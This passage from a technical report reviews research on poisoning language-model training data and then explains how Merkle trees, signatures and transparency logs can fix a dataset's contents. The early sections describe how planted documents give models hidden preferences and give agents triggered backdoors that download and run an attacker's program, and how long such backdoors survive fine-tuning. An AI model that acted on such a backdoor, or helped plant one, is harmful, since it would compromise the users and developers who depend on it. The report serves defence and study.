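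Graf and colleagues studied poison with no trigger. They pretrained five models on text that included short passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and safety examples. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size. Poisoning rates are shares of tokens.

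| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% poison | Base model, 0.1% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The results for the base models fit the idea that the amount of poison matters more than its share. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a poisoning rate of 0.001% meant about 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. At that rate, the effect grew from 3.0 to 11.2 points. At 0.1%, the effect was already near 20 points in the smallest models and had little room to grow.

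Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its planted preference and the largest kept about 14%, even though the largest was trained on 20 times as much poison. When the researchers planted the same kind of passage without question-and-answer labels, the largest model showed no preference for the attacker's company after fine-tuning.

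This is a reason for some caution about DFRLab's forecast that Pravda network pages will almost certainly skew the answers of future models, but it doesn't refute the forecast. The models here were tiny by current standards, and a corpus contains plenty of other text about Boeing and Airbus but may not contain as much about the subjects propagandists choose.

### Actions planted in agents

A planted preference changes what a model writes, but an agent (a model that operates software) can also do damage directly. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads a program from the attacker and executes it.

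The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents. They then trained each model on only clean data, in three stages, to act as a command-line agent. Supervised fine-tuning gave the model examples to imitate. Preference training taught it to favour the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded it when software confirmed that it had completed a task.

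The backdoor survived all three. When the trigger was a kind of text that could appear in an ordinary request, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. Hu and colleagues counted a single success as enough, reasoning that a real agent would meet the trigger many times. The rate for a single try was 50.9%.

All three models were trained on the same amount of poison, but the larger ones retained more of the backdoor. The figures for 32 tries were 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, from the smallest model to the largest. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with preferences, so larger models do not consistently retain more or less of the poison's effect.

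How the documents taught the behaviour mattered even more. The 92.7% came from documents that described the rule in ordinary prose. Documents that demonstrated it in sample conversations reached only 3.2%. With a rare string as the trigger, even the prose documents reached 10.5%.

Post-training sometimes made the backdoor more visible. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average success rate rose from 2.9% after pretraining to 55.9% after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this to the test's format, which the base model hadn't yet learned. A developer who tested only the base model could easily conclude that it was clean. Tests of general ability wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, since the poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones.

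*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a developer unknowingly starts from someone else's backdoored model. Before the developer trained the model further, the backdoor worked every time. Clean supervised fine-tuning reduced its success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After subsequent reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so a one-point change represents a single case.

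Supervised fine-tuning brought out one team's backdoor but removed most of the one built by Zhan and colleagues. They had trained theirs directly on agent tasks, so fine-tuning had nothing more to bring out, which probably explains the difference. In both experiments, reinforcement learning removed little of what remained.

### The claim that 250 documents can corrupt any model

Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents can backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but the behaviour they planted was gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data. People often shorten the result to a claim that 250 documents can permanently corrupt any model, and even careful summaries can encourage this. For example, the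 survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites the result to support a general rule that the number of poisoned samples matters more than the rate, without mentioning that the planted behaviour was gibberish.

Hu and colleagues tried to plant their own backdoor with 250 documents. They trained five models this way, using the ordinary trigger at all three sizes and the rare one at the two smaller sizes. After post-training, none of the models produced the command when tested 32 times on each of about 1,000 prompts.

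Using more documents gave mixed results. For the rare trigger, the table shows the share of prompts on which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | no run |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | no run | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and repeat runs can differ widely. At the full dose of about 500,000 documents, three 4-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seeds scored between 3.8% and 20.0%. The 20.8% in the table may therefore be partly due to chance. The results are too noisy to show whether this behaviour also takes a near-constant number of documents, but if it does, that number is probably far above 250.

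The evidence for "permanently" is even weaker. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor before any post-training. In a 2024 experiment, Yiming Zhang and others found that a gibberish backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but they had poisoned 0.1% of the corpus, hundreds of times the rate in the 13-billion-parameter model.

### Poison in more than one stage

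Developers often get fine-tuning examples and preference data from different suppliers, and an attacker might poison both. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that contained a certain phrase.

Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the fine-tuning data, or 2%, gave the attack a success rate above 90%. Clean preference training then reduced that rate to nearly zero in every model, so a developer who checked the finished model would have had good reason to think the problem was gone.

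Poisoning the preference data too changed the result. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, poisoning up to 4% of the refusals had no effect after clean preference training, and poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave 92.8%. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs gave 100%. The researchers present this as a better use of the same budget, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so the two attacks may not have used the same number of poisoned examples.

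Poisoning both the preference data and the fine-tuning data mattered more with PPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a second model, trained on the preference data, scores the answers. Poisoning 5% of the preference data had almost no effect by itself. Combining it with poisoned fine-tuning data produced a working backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest one.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it, but another of their experiments makes that less certain. They poisoned Llama 3 8B during fine-tuning, gave it clean preference training, and then ran PPO with poisoned data. The later poison didn't revive the backdoor because, at least in that model, the clean training had removed it too thoroughly.

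Whether a backdoor lasts may depend partly on the behaviour it triggers. Safety training contains many examples of refusing harmful requests, and models seem to apply that lesson even when the trigger is present. Yiming Zhang and others likewise found that backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests mostly disappeared in post-training, while the one that made them write gibberish survived. Ordinary post-training has no examples that teach a model not to write gibberish after a strange phrase.

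There are exceptions in both directions. The preferences that Graf and colleagues implanted faded although their fine-tuning data wasn't designed to correct opinions about aircraft makers. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and others trained backdoors into Anthropic's models and found that the backdoors survived safety training, especially in the larger models.

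## How a Merkle tree fixes the contents of a dataset

A few hundred poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a model trained on many millions, so an integrity check has to detect a change to any single record. A Merkle tree makes this possible with a 32-byte value. To build the tree, a program hashes each record, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the root hash, is left. The root hash depends on every record, so someone who has the correct one can check the whole dataset, or one record out of a billion, without trusting the server that supplied the data.

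### Building the tree

The same record must produce the same bytes on every computer, so the builder first chooses a standard byte format. Without one, one program might write a record's label before its file name and another after it, or they might store an accented letter in different ways. A person would see the same record, but the hashes would differ. In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, a proposal for valuing training data, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) deal with this problem for a model's parameters by writing the fields in a fixed order and rounding every weight to eight decimal places before hashing.

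The hash does not protect anything that the standard form discards. Two weights that differ only far beyond the eighth decimal place have the same hash in that scheme, which probably does little harm. But if a dataset's standard form ignored capitalization or invisible characters, anyone could change those without changing the root hash. It is safest to hash exactly the bytes that the training program will read.

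Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, has precise rules for the next steps. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give one formula for leaves, the hashes of individual records, and another for the parents above them:

leaf = H(0x00 ‖ record)

parent = H(0x01 ‖ left child ‖ right child)

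Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, ‖ joins two byte strings end to end, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values 0 and 1. The program hashes each record into a leaf, joins neighbouring leaves under a parent, and repeats this level by level until it reaches the root.

If the number of records isn't a power of two, the rules split the list at the largest power of two smaller than its length, build a tree over each part and join the two roots. Seven records split into four and three, and the three split into two and one. The number of records therefore determines the tree's shape.

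### The forgery that the prefixes prevent

Without the prefixes 0x00 and 0x01, each parent hash would be the plain hash of the 64-byte string formed by joining its two children's hashes. Someone could present that string as a record, and its leaf hash would equal the parent hash. A dataset of four such strings, taken from a tree of eight records, would have the same root hash as the eight real records.

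An outsider would gain little from this, because the strings look like random bytes. A dishonest maintainer could gain more by hashing two poisoned records, joining the hashes and including the result in the dataset as a single record that looks like noise. An auditor who read the dataset would find no poison, but the maintainer could later give a trainer the two poisoned records and show that both belong under the published root hash.

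The prefixes prevent this because the input to a leaf hash always starts with 0x00 and the input to a parent hash with 0x01, so no string can serve as both. The rule goes back to the first version of the standard, *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013). Xu and colleagues leave the prefixes out of their published formulas, so a tree built exactly as they describe would be open to the forgery unless the checker also knew how many records to expect.

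### Eight road signs

This example uses eight labelled photographs of road signs, numbered 0 to 7. Real SHA-256 values are 64 characters long, so the example uses a two-digit toy hash instead. The leaves are invented numbers, and each parent is the last two digits of 3 × left child + 7 × right child. For instance, the leaves of records 0 and 1 are 14 and 58, so their parent is 48, the last two digits of 42 + 406 = 448. The toy hash omits the prefixes, and it offers no security because it has only 100 possible values.

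Someone now changes the label of record 5 from "stop" to "speed limit". The photograph stays the same, but the leaf also depends on the label, so the leaf changes from 90 to 44.

| Layer | Original dataset | After the label flip |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves, records 0 to 7 | 14, 58, 83, 27, 61, 90, 35, 76 | 14, 58, 83, 27, 61, **44**, 35, 76 |
| Parents of two records | 48, 38, 13, 37 | 48, 38, **91**, 37 |
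| Parents of four records | 10, 98 | 10, **32** |
| Root hash | 16 | **54** |

Four of the tree's fifteen hashes change, one in each layer. In a tree over a billion records, one flipped label would change at most 31 of about two billion hashes.

A trainer whose copy has a root hash of 54 instead of 16 knows that something is different, but not where. To locate the change, they ask the maintainer for the two hashes below the original root, which are 10 and 98. The trainer has 10 and 32, so the left half matches and the change is in the right half. The two original hashes below 98 are 13 and 37, and the trainer has 91 and 37, which narrows the change to records 4 and 5. The original leaves for those records are 61 and 90, and the trainer has 61 and 44, so record 5 was altered.

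The trainer needed six hashes from the maintainer, two for each layer below the root. With a billion records, finding one altered record takes about 60 hashes, or 1.9 kilobytes. The trainer could get these hashes from an untrusted server, because the trainer can check that each pair combines to give the parent hash already received. Somebody must still have the original tree or a clean copy of the data to rebuild it from.

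This search is fast only when few records have changed. In the Conceptual Captions dataset, most of the surviving images no longer matched their old hashes. Almost every branch of a tree over those images would differ, so comparing the leaves one by one would be simpler.

### Proving that one record belongs

Suppose the trainer has the right root hash, 16, and wants only record 5. An untrusted server sends the record with three hashes, 61, 37 and 10. These form an inclusion proof, the neighbouring hashes that the trainer needs to get from the record to the root:

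1. Hash the record to get its leaf, 90.
2. Put 61 on the left: 3 × 61 + 7 × 90 = 813, which gives 13.
3. Put 37 on the right: 3 × 13 + 7 × 37 = 298, which gives 98.
4. Put 10 on the left: 3 × 10 + 7 × 98 = 716, which gives 16.

The result matches the root hash, so the record belongs. If the server had sent the record with its label flipped, the trainer would have started from 44 and reached 54. With real hashes, where *h* with a number stands for the hash covering those records, the same check is:

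H(0x01 ‖ *h*₀₋₃ ‖ H(0x01 ‖ H(0x01 ‖ *h*₄ ‖ H(0x00 ‖ record 5)) ‖ *h*₆₋₇)) = root hash

The record's position determines which side each neighbouring hash goes on. In binary, 5 is 101. Reading from the right, a 1 means the neighbour goes on the left, and a 0 means it goes on the right. A server can't pass off record 5 as record 4, because the trainer would join the hashes in the wrong order and get a result that doesn't match the root. Incomplete trees need a small adjustment, which Laurie and colleagues describe.

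Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to a membership proof. Since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion, proving membership among a billion records takes about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. For a dataset of 9,600 records, a proof needs at most 14 hashes. Under the Certificate Transparency rules, proofs for the last 128 records need only 10 because those records are closer to the root.

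An inclusion proof can't show that a record is absent. To confirm that a dataset doesn't contain a certain picture, a photographer would need the full list of hashes or a tree with its records sorted by picture hash. In a sorted tree, proofs for two neighbouring records show that nothing lies between them.

### When a simpler hash is enough

A maintainer could instead publish one hash of the whole file, or a flat list with one hash for each record. A trainer who uses the list needs to trust only a hash of the list itself. The trainer therefore needs to trust only 32 bytes with any of the three methods, but the methods differ in how much else the trainer has to download.

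| For a billion records | One hash of the file | List of record hashes | Merkle tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| To check one record | The rest of the file | The list, 32 gigabytes | About 960 bytes |
| To find one altered record | A clean copy of the file | The list, 32 gigabytes | About 1.9 kilobytes |

One hash is enough for a trainer who downloads a finished file and only has to decide whether to use it. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) proposes a Merkle tree for about 9,600 traffic recordings, each labelled with one of six vehicle types. The trainer computes the root hash before loading any data and stops if it is wrong. A single hash of the manifest, the file listing every recording's label and hashes, would catch the same flipped labels. The tree would also let someone check a single recording, but so would a full list of 9,600 hashes, which takes up only about 307 kilobytes.

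A flat list of hashes works well for images that the trainer has to download from the web. Many images will fail the check for harmless reasons, and the trainer needs a separate result for each. The trainer will read every record anyway, so fetching 32 more bytes for each adds little to the download. A tree is most useful to someone who wants to check a few records from a huge dataset, or to compare two large copies that should be nearly identical.

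Speed is another reason to avoid a single hash for very large datasets. SHA-256 has to process a file in order, so several machines can't share the work. At two gigabytes a second, hashing 300 terabytes of images would take about 42 hours. A hundred machines hashing separate records at that speed would finish in 25 minutes, whether the hashes then went into a list or a tree.

The tree adds little work. A billion records need 999,999,999 parent hashes, but each is computed from only 65 bytes, or 65 gigabytes in all. Storing every hash in the tree takes about 64 gigabytes, twice as much as storing only the record hashes. A trainer who only wants to recompute the root doesn't have to store them. In the procedure that Laurie and colleagues describe, a program reads the records in order and merges each pair of branches as soon as both are complete. For a billion records, it never holds more than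 about 30 hashes at once, or roughly a kilobyte.

The builder can make the tree smaller by putting many records under one leaf. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking training done by an outside company, allows a leaf to cover either one record or a larger chunk of the data. Larger chunks require fewer hashes, but checking one record then means downloading its whole chunk, and a mismatch shows only which chunk has changed.

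### Details missing from the hash

A badly designed Merkle tree can pass every ordinary test, because the same dataset always gives the same root hash and most changes produce a different one. The flaw shows only when someone changes something the hashes don't cover.

Leaving the label out of the hashed data is the most serious mistake, because flipping a label then doesn't change the root hash. Xu and colleagues leave out even more in one part of their system, a ledger that connects a dataset to the model trained on it, where they compute the dataset root from the documents' ID numbers alone. Someone could rewrite a document, keep its ID and still match the root. The design is safe only if each ID is a hash of the document's contents.

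Dahme's leaves cover the ID, the label, a hash of the sound recording and a hash of the spectrogram, the picture of the sound that the model learns from. That includes everything important, but the trainer has to compute the file hashes from the files. If they copy the hashes from the manifest and rebuild the tree, they check only the manifest, and an altered recording would pass as long as the manifest still listed its old hash.

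The order of training examples can also matter. Clean examples that come after the poison can weaken a backdoor, so an attacker might want to move poison towards the end. The Certificate Transparency formula protects the order because swapping two different children changes their parent's hash. Sorting each pair of hashes before joining them makes proofs slightly simpler but removes that protection. Su and colleagues protect the order explicitly by hashing each record with its position.

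### Repeated records and the missing count

When a layer has an odd number of hashes, Xu and colleagues pair the last one with a copy of itself. With three records, A, B and C, their tree pairs the hash of A with the hash of B, and the hash of C with its copy. A dataset of four records, A, B, C and C, therefore has the same root hash.

The effect can be much greater in a larger dataset. In a tree built this way over 9,600 records, the layers would halve evenly until one had 75 hashes, each covering 128 records. The program would copy the last hash in that layer and in three of the layers above it.

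As a result, a dataset of 16,384 records would have the same root hash as the original 9,600. In the larger dataset, the last 128 records would appear 16 times each, along with extra copies of some earlier ones. If only those 128 records were poisoned, the share of poisoned records would rise from 1.3% to 12.5%. The server hosting the data could make this change without finding a SHA-256 collision.

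Under the Certificate Transparency rules, a hash without a partner moves up the tree unchanged until it can be paired with another branch's hash, so no record is copied to make a pair. In a tree of seven records, the proof for the seventh contains two hashes, while the proof for each of the other six contains three.

The maintainer should also publish the number of records with the root hash, since the root alone doesn't reveal it. Anyone expecting 9,600 records would then reject a dataset of 16,384. Laurie and colleagues' procedure for checking an inclusion proof requires the number and rejects any position beyond the end of the list. The trainer must get the number from the same trusted source as the root, because an attacker who could change the number could defeat the check.

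### Fields that run together

Two different records can also produce the same bytes before any hashing takes place. Dahme gives this formula for a leaf:

leaf = SHA-256(ID ‖ label ‖ recording hash ‖ spectrogram hash)

The two hashes at the end have a fixed length, so it is clear where they begin, but nothing marks the boundary between the ID and the label. If the labels were numbers, a recording called "clip-1" with label 12 and one called "clip-11" with label 2 would both start with "clip-112". An attacker could change the recording's name and label together without changing the leaf.

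Dahme's own dataset probably doesn't have this problem, because none of its six class names (car, tram, truck, bus, motorcycle and bicycle) ends with another. Single-digit codes would be safe for the same reason. In both cases, there is only one valid way to split the text, as long as the checking program rejects unknown labels. But the formula would be unsafe for a dataset with more than ten numbered classes, and a developer who copied it would get no warning.

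The remedy is to write the length of each field before its contents. The first record then starts with "6:clip-1" and "2:12", and the second with "7:clip-11" and "1:2". A separator such as a comma also works, but only if no field can contain it.

### Guessing what a hash covers

A maintainer might publish hashes of a private dataset to fix its contents without revealing them. Nobody can run SHA-256 backwards, but an outsider can hash guesses and compare them with the published hashes. This is easy when a record is short or mostly known. Someone who already had one of Dahme's recordings, its ID and its spectrogram could work out its label by hashing six candidate leaves.

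Inclusion proofs make this easier because they contain hashes of other records. In the example above, the proof for record 5 includes the leaf of record 4. If record 4 were a line from a medical database, anyone who receives the proof could test guesses about the patient it describes.

A salt, a secret random value added to each record before hashing, prevents this:

leaf = H(0x00 ‖ salt ‖ record)

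With a 16-byte salt, someone who guessed the record correctly would still have to try up to 2¹²⁸ salts to confirm it. The maintainer reveals a record's salt only to people allowed to see that record. Each record needs its own salt, since revealing a shared one would expose all the other records to guessing. All the salts should have the same length, so nobody can move the boundary between salt and record.

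Xu and colleagues add a random value when they commit to a model's parameters, and explain that this value keeps the parameters hidden. They don't add one to the documents in their Merkle tree, although they present the tree as a way to commit to a dataset without revealing the documents. Someone might therefore be able to guess short answers or labels, though long documents would be hard to guess.

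Salts take up about 16 gigabytes for a billion records, and a maintainer who loses them can no longer show that the data matches the root hash. There is no reason to use them for a public corpus.

### What a matching root hash proves

Suppose a trainer has the correct root hash and record count, and every field is encoded unambiguously as bytes. If the trainer's dataset produces the same root, its records are the ones the maintainer hashed, in the same order, unless someone has found a hash collision. An inclusion proof supports the same conclusion about one record at one position.

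Suppose two different datasets of the same size have the same root hash. Each root is the hash of its two children joined together. If the children differ between the datasets, two different inputs have produced the same hash, which is a collision. If the children are the same, the comparison repeats one level down, on a branch that contains a differing record. Because the records at the bottom differ, there must be a collision at some level. Anyone who could forge a dataset this way could therefore also find a collision in SHA-256.

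This property is called binding. Su and colleagues list it among their assumptions, and Xu and colleagues base it on SHA-256's resistance to collisions. Binding is an assumption in both cases, because nobody has proved that SHA-256 collisions are hard to find. Cryptographers rely on this assumption because many people have tried to find collisions and failed.

An outsider has to find data that matches an existing hash, which is slightly easier with a large tree because there are more hashes to match. With two billion hashes, SHA-256's strength against this attack falls from 256 bits to about 225, which makes no practical difference.

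Quantum computers could reduce these margins. Dahme writes that SHA-256 would keep 128 bits of security against Grover's algorithm, a quantum method for searching through possible inputs. That figure applies to matching an existing hash. A dishonest maintainer needs only a collision, which a different quantum algorithm could in theory find in about 2⁸⁵ steps. That algorithm would need so much quantum memory that it may never be practical.

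### SHA-256 in 2026

No attack published by early December 2026 produces collisions in full SHA-256. In November, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, recommended that a planned upgrade use the hash function Keccak-256 rather than SHA-256 or several newer functions. Danga (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* that they wanted a function that could protect the network for decades with a wide margin of safety.

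According to HeadTopics' *Ethereum Foundation Selects Keccak-256 Hash Function For Network Security*, the best collision attack on SHA-256 reaches 38 of its 64 rounds, while the best on Keccak-256 reaches 5 of 24. Counts for SHA-256 vary, partly because some attacks let the attacker choose an internal starting value that is fixed in normal use. Existing SHA-256 roots aren't made unsafe by these attacks, since even a count of 38 leaves 26 rounds unbroken. Keccak-256's larger margin is still a reason to prefer it for a system that will be hard to change later.

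AI models have begun to find weaknesses in cryptographic methods other than hash functions. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a shortened version of the AES cipher. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) wrote that the model's failure to attack full AES was perhaps more significant. The prediction in that title covers hash functions as well as ciphers like AES, but one model's failure is limited evidence about later models.

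Such an assumption has already failed for SHA-1, an older hash function. Git, a program for tracking versions of files, identifies each version by a hash that works much like a Merkle root, and it has traditionally used SHA-1. *Solving for faster SHA-1 collision detection* (Reis, 2026) explains that practical attacks can now produce SHA-1 collisions even when the attacker chooses how each file begins. Software can detect files made with these attacks, but in Reis's test on Git's own source code, detection took about 60% of the checking time. A SHA-1 version identifier is therefore a poor way to fix the contents of a dataset whose supplier might be dishonest.

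A maintainer can prepare for a similar failure of SHA-256 by publishing a second root hash made with an unrelated function, such as Keccak-256. A trainer who checks both is protected as long as one of the functions remains secure. The maintainer has to compute the second root from a copy they still trust, so this is best done before anyone breaks SHA-256.

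## Checking a dataset against a trusted root hash

A root hash protects a trainer only if an attacker can't replace it along with the data. If a maintainer posts both on the same web page, anyone who can edit that page can defeat the check.

This kind of access can be easy to get. Programs log in to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and datasets, with secret codes called tokens. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers found 1,681 leaked tokens. A token that allows uploads could let an attacker change a dataset and its root together.

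One defence is to keep a copy of the root in a second location. Carlini and colleagues store their own copy of the image hashes for some datasets in Google's cloud, so an attacker would have to alter both copies to fool a trainer who compares them. This works well for a dataset that never changes. A maintainer who releases a new version every month would have to get each new root to the second location safely, so a digital signature is more convenient.

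### Signing the root

If the maintainer signs the root, the trainer can download it from any server, even an untrusted one. The signature should also cover the number of records, the dataset's name and its version. If it leaves out the version, an attacker could send the trainer a release from before the maintainer cleaned the data, along with that release's genuine signature.

Trainers still need the right public key. Hugging Face keeps datasets in Git, a version-tracking program. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* warns that Git lets anyone record a change under someone else's name. Users can sign their changes, and the site marks a change as "Verified" if the signature matches a public key in the user's account. But someone who took over the account could probably upload their own key and get the same mark.

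Checking these signatures without relying on the website is harder. In an undated forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user asked where to find other people's public keys and was told that Hugging Face didn't yet offer this. Git's own verification command could therefore fail on a change that the website marked as verified. The signatures also share the weakness of Git's SHA-1 hashes.

Few publishers sign their releases. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face used signed changes. The Python Package Index, the main public collection of Python software, stopped accepting signatures in 2023 because few people used them and a significant share couldn't be verified.

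### Stolen keys

The owner of a signing key has to keep it secret for years. Anyone who steals it can sign poisoned datasets until the owner notices the theft and trainers stop accepting the key.

Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, avoids long-lived keys. The maintainer's computer creates a new pair of keys, and the maintainer logs in through a company such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate, typically valid for 10 minutes, that connects the new public key to that login. The computer signs the dataset's hash and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log. Rekor returns an inclusion proof, which the maintainer publishes with the data. The computer can then delete the secret key.

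A trainer has to know whose signature to expect. Attackers have uploaded models under names similar to well-known organisations, and Sigstore would give them valid certificates for their own logins. The trainer therefore has to enter the expected identity into the verification program. IBM's *signature verification* instructions for its Granite models, for example, give the exact email address that should appear.

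Short-lived keys don't help if someone steals the maintainer's login, since the thief can request a new certificate. However, the forged signature then leaves an entry in a public log under the maintainer's name. A rogue insider can also still sign models, and the log helps only if someone at the company watches it and recognises an entry that nobody authorised. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore overstates the protection when it presents the log as a way to prevent an insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them.

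### How a log proves that its history is intact

A transparency log is a public list to which entries can be added but not changed or removed without detection. Developers built the first large system of this kind, Certificate Transparency, after hackers broke into the website certificate issuer DigiNotar in 2011. A log for datasets would store a signed root hash in each entry and build its own Merkle tree over the entries.

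The log's operator signs the root of that tree each time it grows. To show that the older entries have not changed, the operator supplies a consistency proof, a short list of hashes that connects an old root to a new one.

The toy hash from the road-sign example shows how this works. Let the same eight leaves now stand for eight log entries. A trainer visited the log when it had six entries and saved its root, 21. The log now has eight entries and a root of 16. The operator sends three hashes: 10, which covers entries 0 to 3; 13, which covers entries 4 and 5; and 37, which covers entries 6 and 7. The trainer makes three calculations:

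1. Join 10 and 13: 3 × 10 + 7 × 13 = 121, which gives 21, the old root.
2. Join 13 and 37: 3 × 13 + 7 × 37 = 298, which gives 98.
3. Join 10 and 98: 3 × 10 + 7 × 98 = 716, which gives 16, the new root.

The hashes 10 and 13 cover the first six entries and lead to both roots, so those entries haven't changed.

Suppose a publisher persuades the operator to replace entry 2, which changes its leaf from 83 to 20. The hash covering entries 0 to 3 becomes 87, and the log's new root becomes 47. If the operator sends 87, the trainer's first calculation gives 52 instead of the saved 21. If the operator sends 10, the last calculation gives 16 instead of 47. With a real hash function, the operator would need a collision to satisfy both calculations.

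The proof stays short as the log grows. For a log with a billion entries, it contains at most 31 hashes, or just under a kilobyte. The trainer only has to save the old root and the number of entries it covered.

### Comparing what different people see

A dishonest operator could keep two logs, one containing the root hash of a clean dataset and the other the root hash of a poisoned one, and show each log to a different trainer. Both trainers would receive valid consistency proofs because the operator would only append to each log.

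Trainers can check whether a log operator has shown them different histories by comparing the signed log roots they received. If the logs have the same number of entries but different roots, the histories differ. If one log is longer, the trainers can ask for a consistency proof between the two roots, which the operator can't produce if the histories conflict. The operator's signatures on the two roots are then evidence that anyone can check.

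Trainers rarely compare roots with each other, so some logs use witnesses, which are independent organisations that record the last root they saw. A witness asks for a consistency proof before it signs each new root. Trainers who require signatures from several witnesses can be fairly confident that they see the same log as everyone else, unless the witnesses collude.

Meiklejohn and colleagues found that checking a Sigstore signature added about 6 milliseconds to the time needed for hashing, partly because the check runs entirely offline. An offline check confirms that an entry is in a log that Sigstore has signed. It doesn't compare that log with the version other people see, so the trainer relies on others to make that comparison.

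A publisher can also send different data to different people without any help from the log's operator. The publisher signs two roots for the same version of the dataset, puts both in the log and gives a different one to each of two trainers. Both inclusion proofs are valid. Meiklejohn and colleagues write that logging lets users be sure they see the same version as everyone else, but this holds only if somebody searches the log for a second entry, so a careful trainer would look up every root logged for that version.

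Carlini and colleagues proposed a log of this kind for web-scale datasets, containing the image addresses, captions and hashes. The log would make it harder for a compromised maintainer to send different lists to different trainers undetected. It would also give outsiders a shared list in which to find false captions and expired addresses. They recommended similar logs for the programs that download the data, since an altered program could skip its hash checks.

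### What signing tools offer for datasets

Current signing tools were designed mainly for finished models. Sigstore's announcement of version 1.0 of its model-signing program describes datasets as a future extension. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released in October, was still labelled alpha, an early stage of development.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a related standard, in which a signed manifest lists the hash of every file in a collection. The collection can include datasets as well as a model's parameters and settings. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, is an industry group. Speakers at SciPy 2025, a conference on scientific software, presented an extension of this work to datasets.

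The manifest is a flat list of files, so a mismatch shows which file changed but not which record, and one file could contain a million records. OMS also lets people sign with ordinary keys or with certificates they issue themselves. These signatures may not appear in any public log, so a valid OMS signature doesn't always provide a log's protection.

According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), developers have added the standard to Google's Kaggle and to NGC, NVIDIA's site for AI software. Both sites use it for models.

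Some publishers voluntarily sign their data. SFO Museum, at San Francisco's airport, signs the embeddings it publishes, which are long lists of numbers that represent items so a computer can compare them. Cope (2026) explains in *Asserting claims* that people can't spot-check embeddings by eye, so small changes could easily go unnoticed. Small changes to many training datasets could go unnoticed for the same reason.

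Hugging Face also offers a simpler check that doesn't use signatures. Its hf program, described in the *Command Line Interface (CLI)* guide, can compare a downloaded dataset with the hashes on the site. This will detect a damaged download or a file altered on the trainer's computer, but not poison added by someone who controls the dataset's page, because the data and the hashes come from the same place. By default, the program only warns about extra files, so a trainer who ignores warnings could train on a file that an attacker added.

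### The gap between checking and training

If a trainer verifies a dataset on Monday and starts training on Friday, someone could alter it in the four days between. An insider with access to the storage could do so without forging anything. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention one real case of insider tampering, in which ByteDance, TikTok's owner, dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with the training of its models.

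Storing the verified copy where nobody can write to it makes tampering harder. A second check just before training is rarely slow enough to justify skipping it. In tests by Meiklejohn and colleagues, a large server took 13 minutes to hash a one-terabyte file, compared with 69 minutes to save it. However, part of a dataset may sit in storage for weeks after a long training run begins, and a check done before the run can't detect changes made during that time.

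Checking each record as the training program loads it closes most of this gap. OpenFL, a system for training a model on data held by several organisations, can do this. Its *Verifiable Datasets and Data Sources* describes a stored root hash that the software uses as a reference when it loads items.

Shuffling makes it harder to check a dataset against its root hash during training. A program can recompute a Merkle root with about 30 hashes in memory, but only if it reads the records in their original order. During training, the records arrive in random order, often mixed with records from other datasets that have their own roots.

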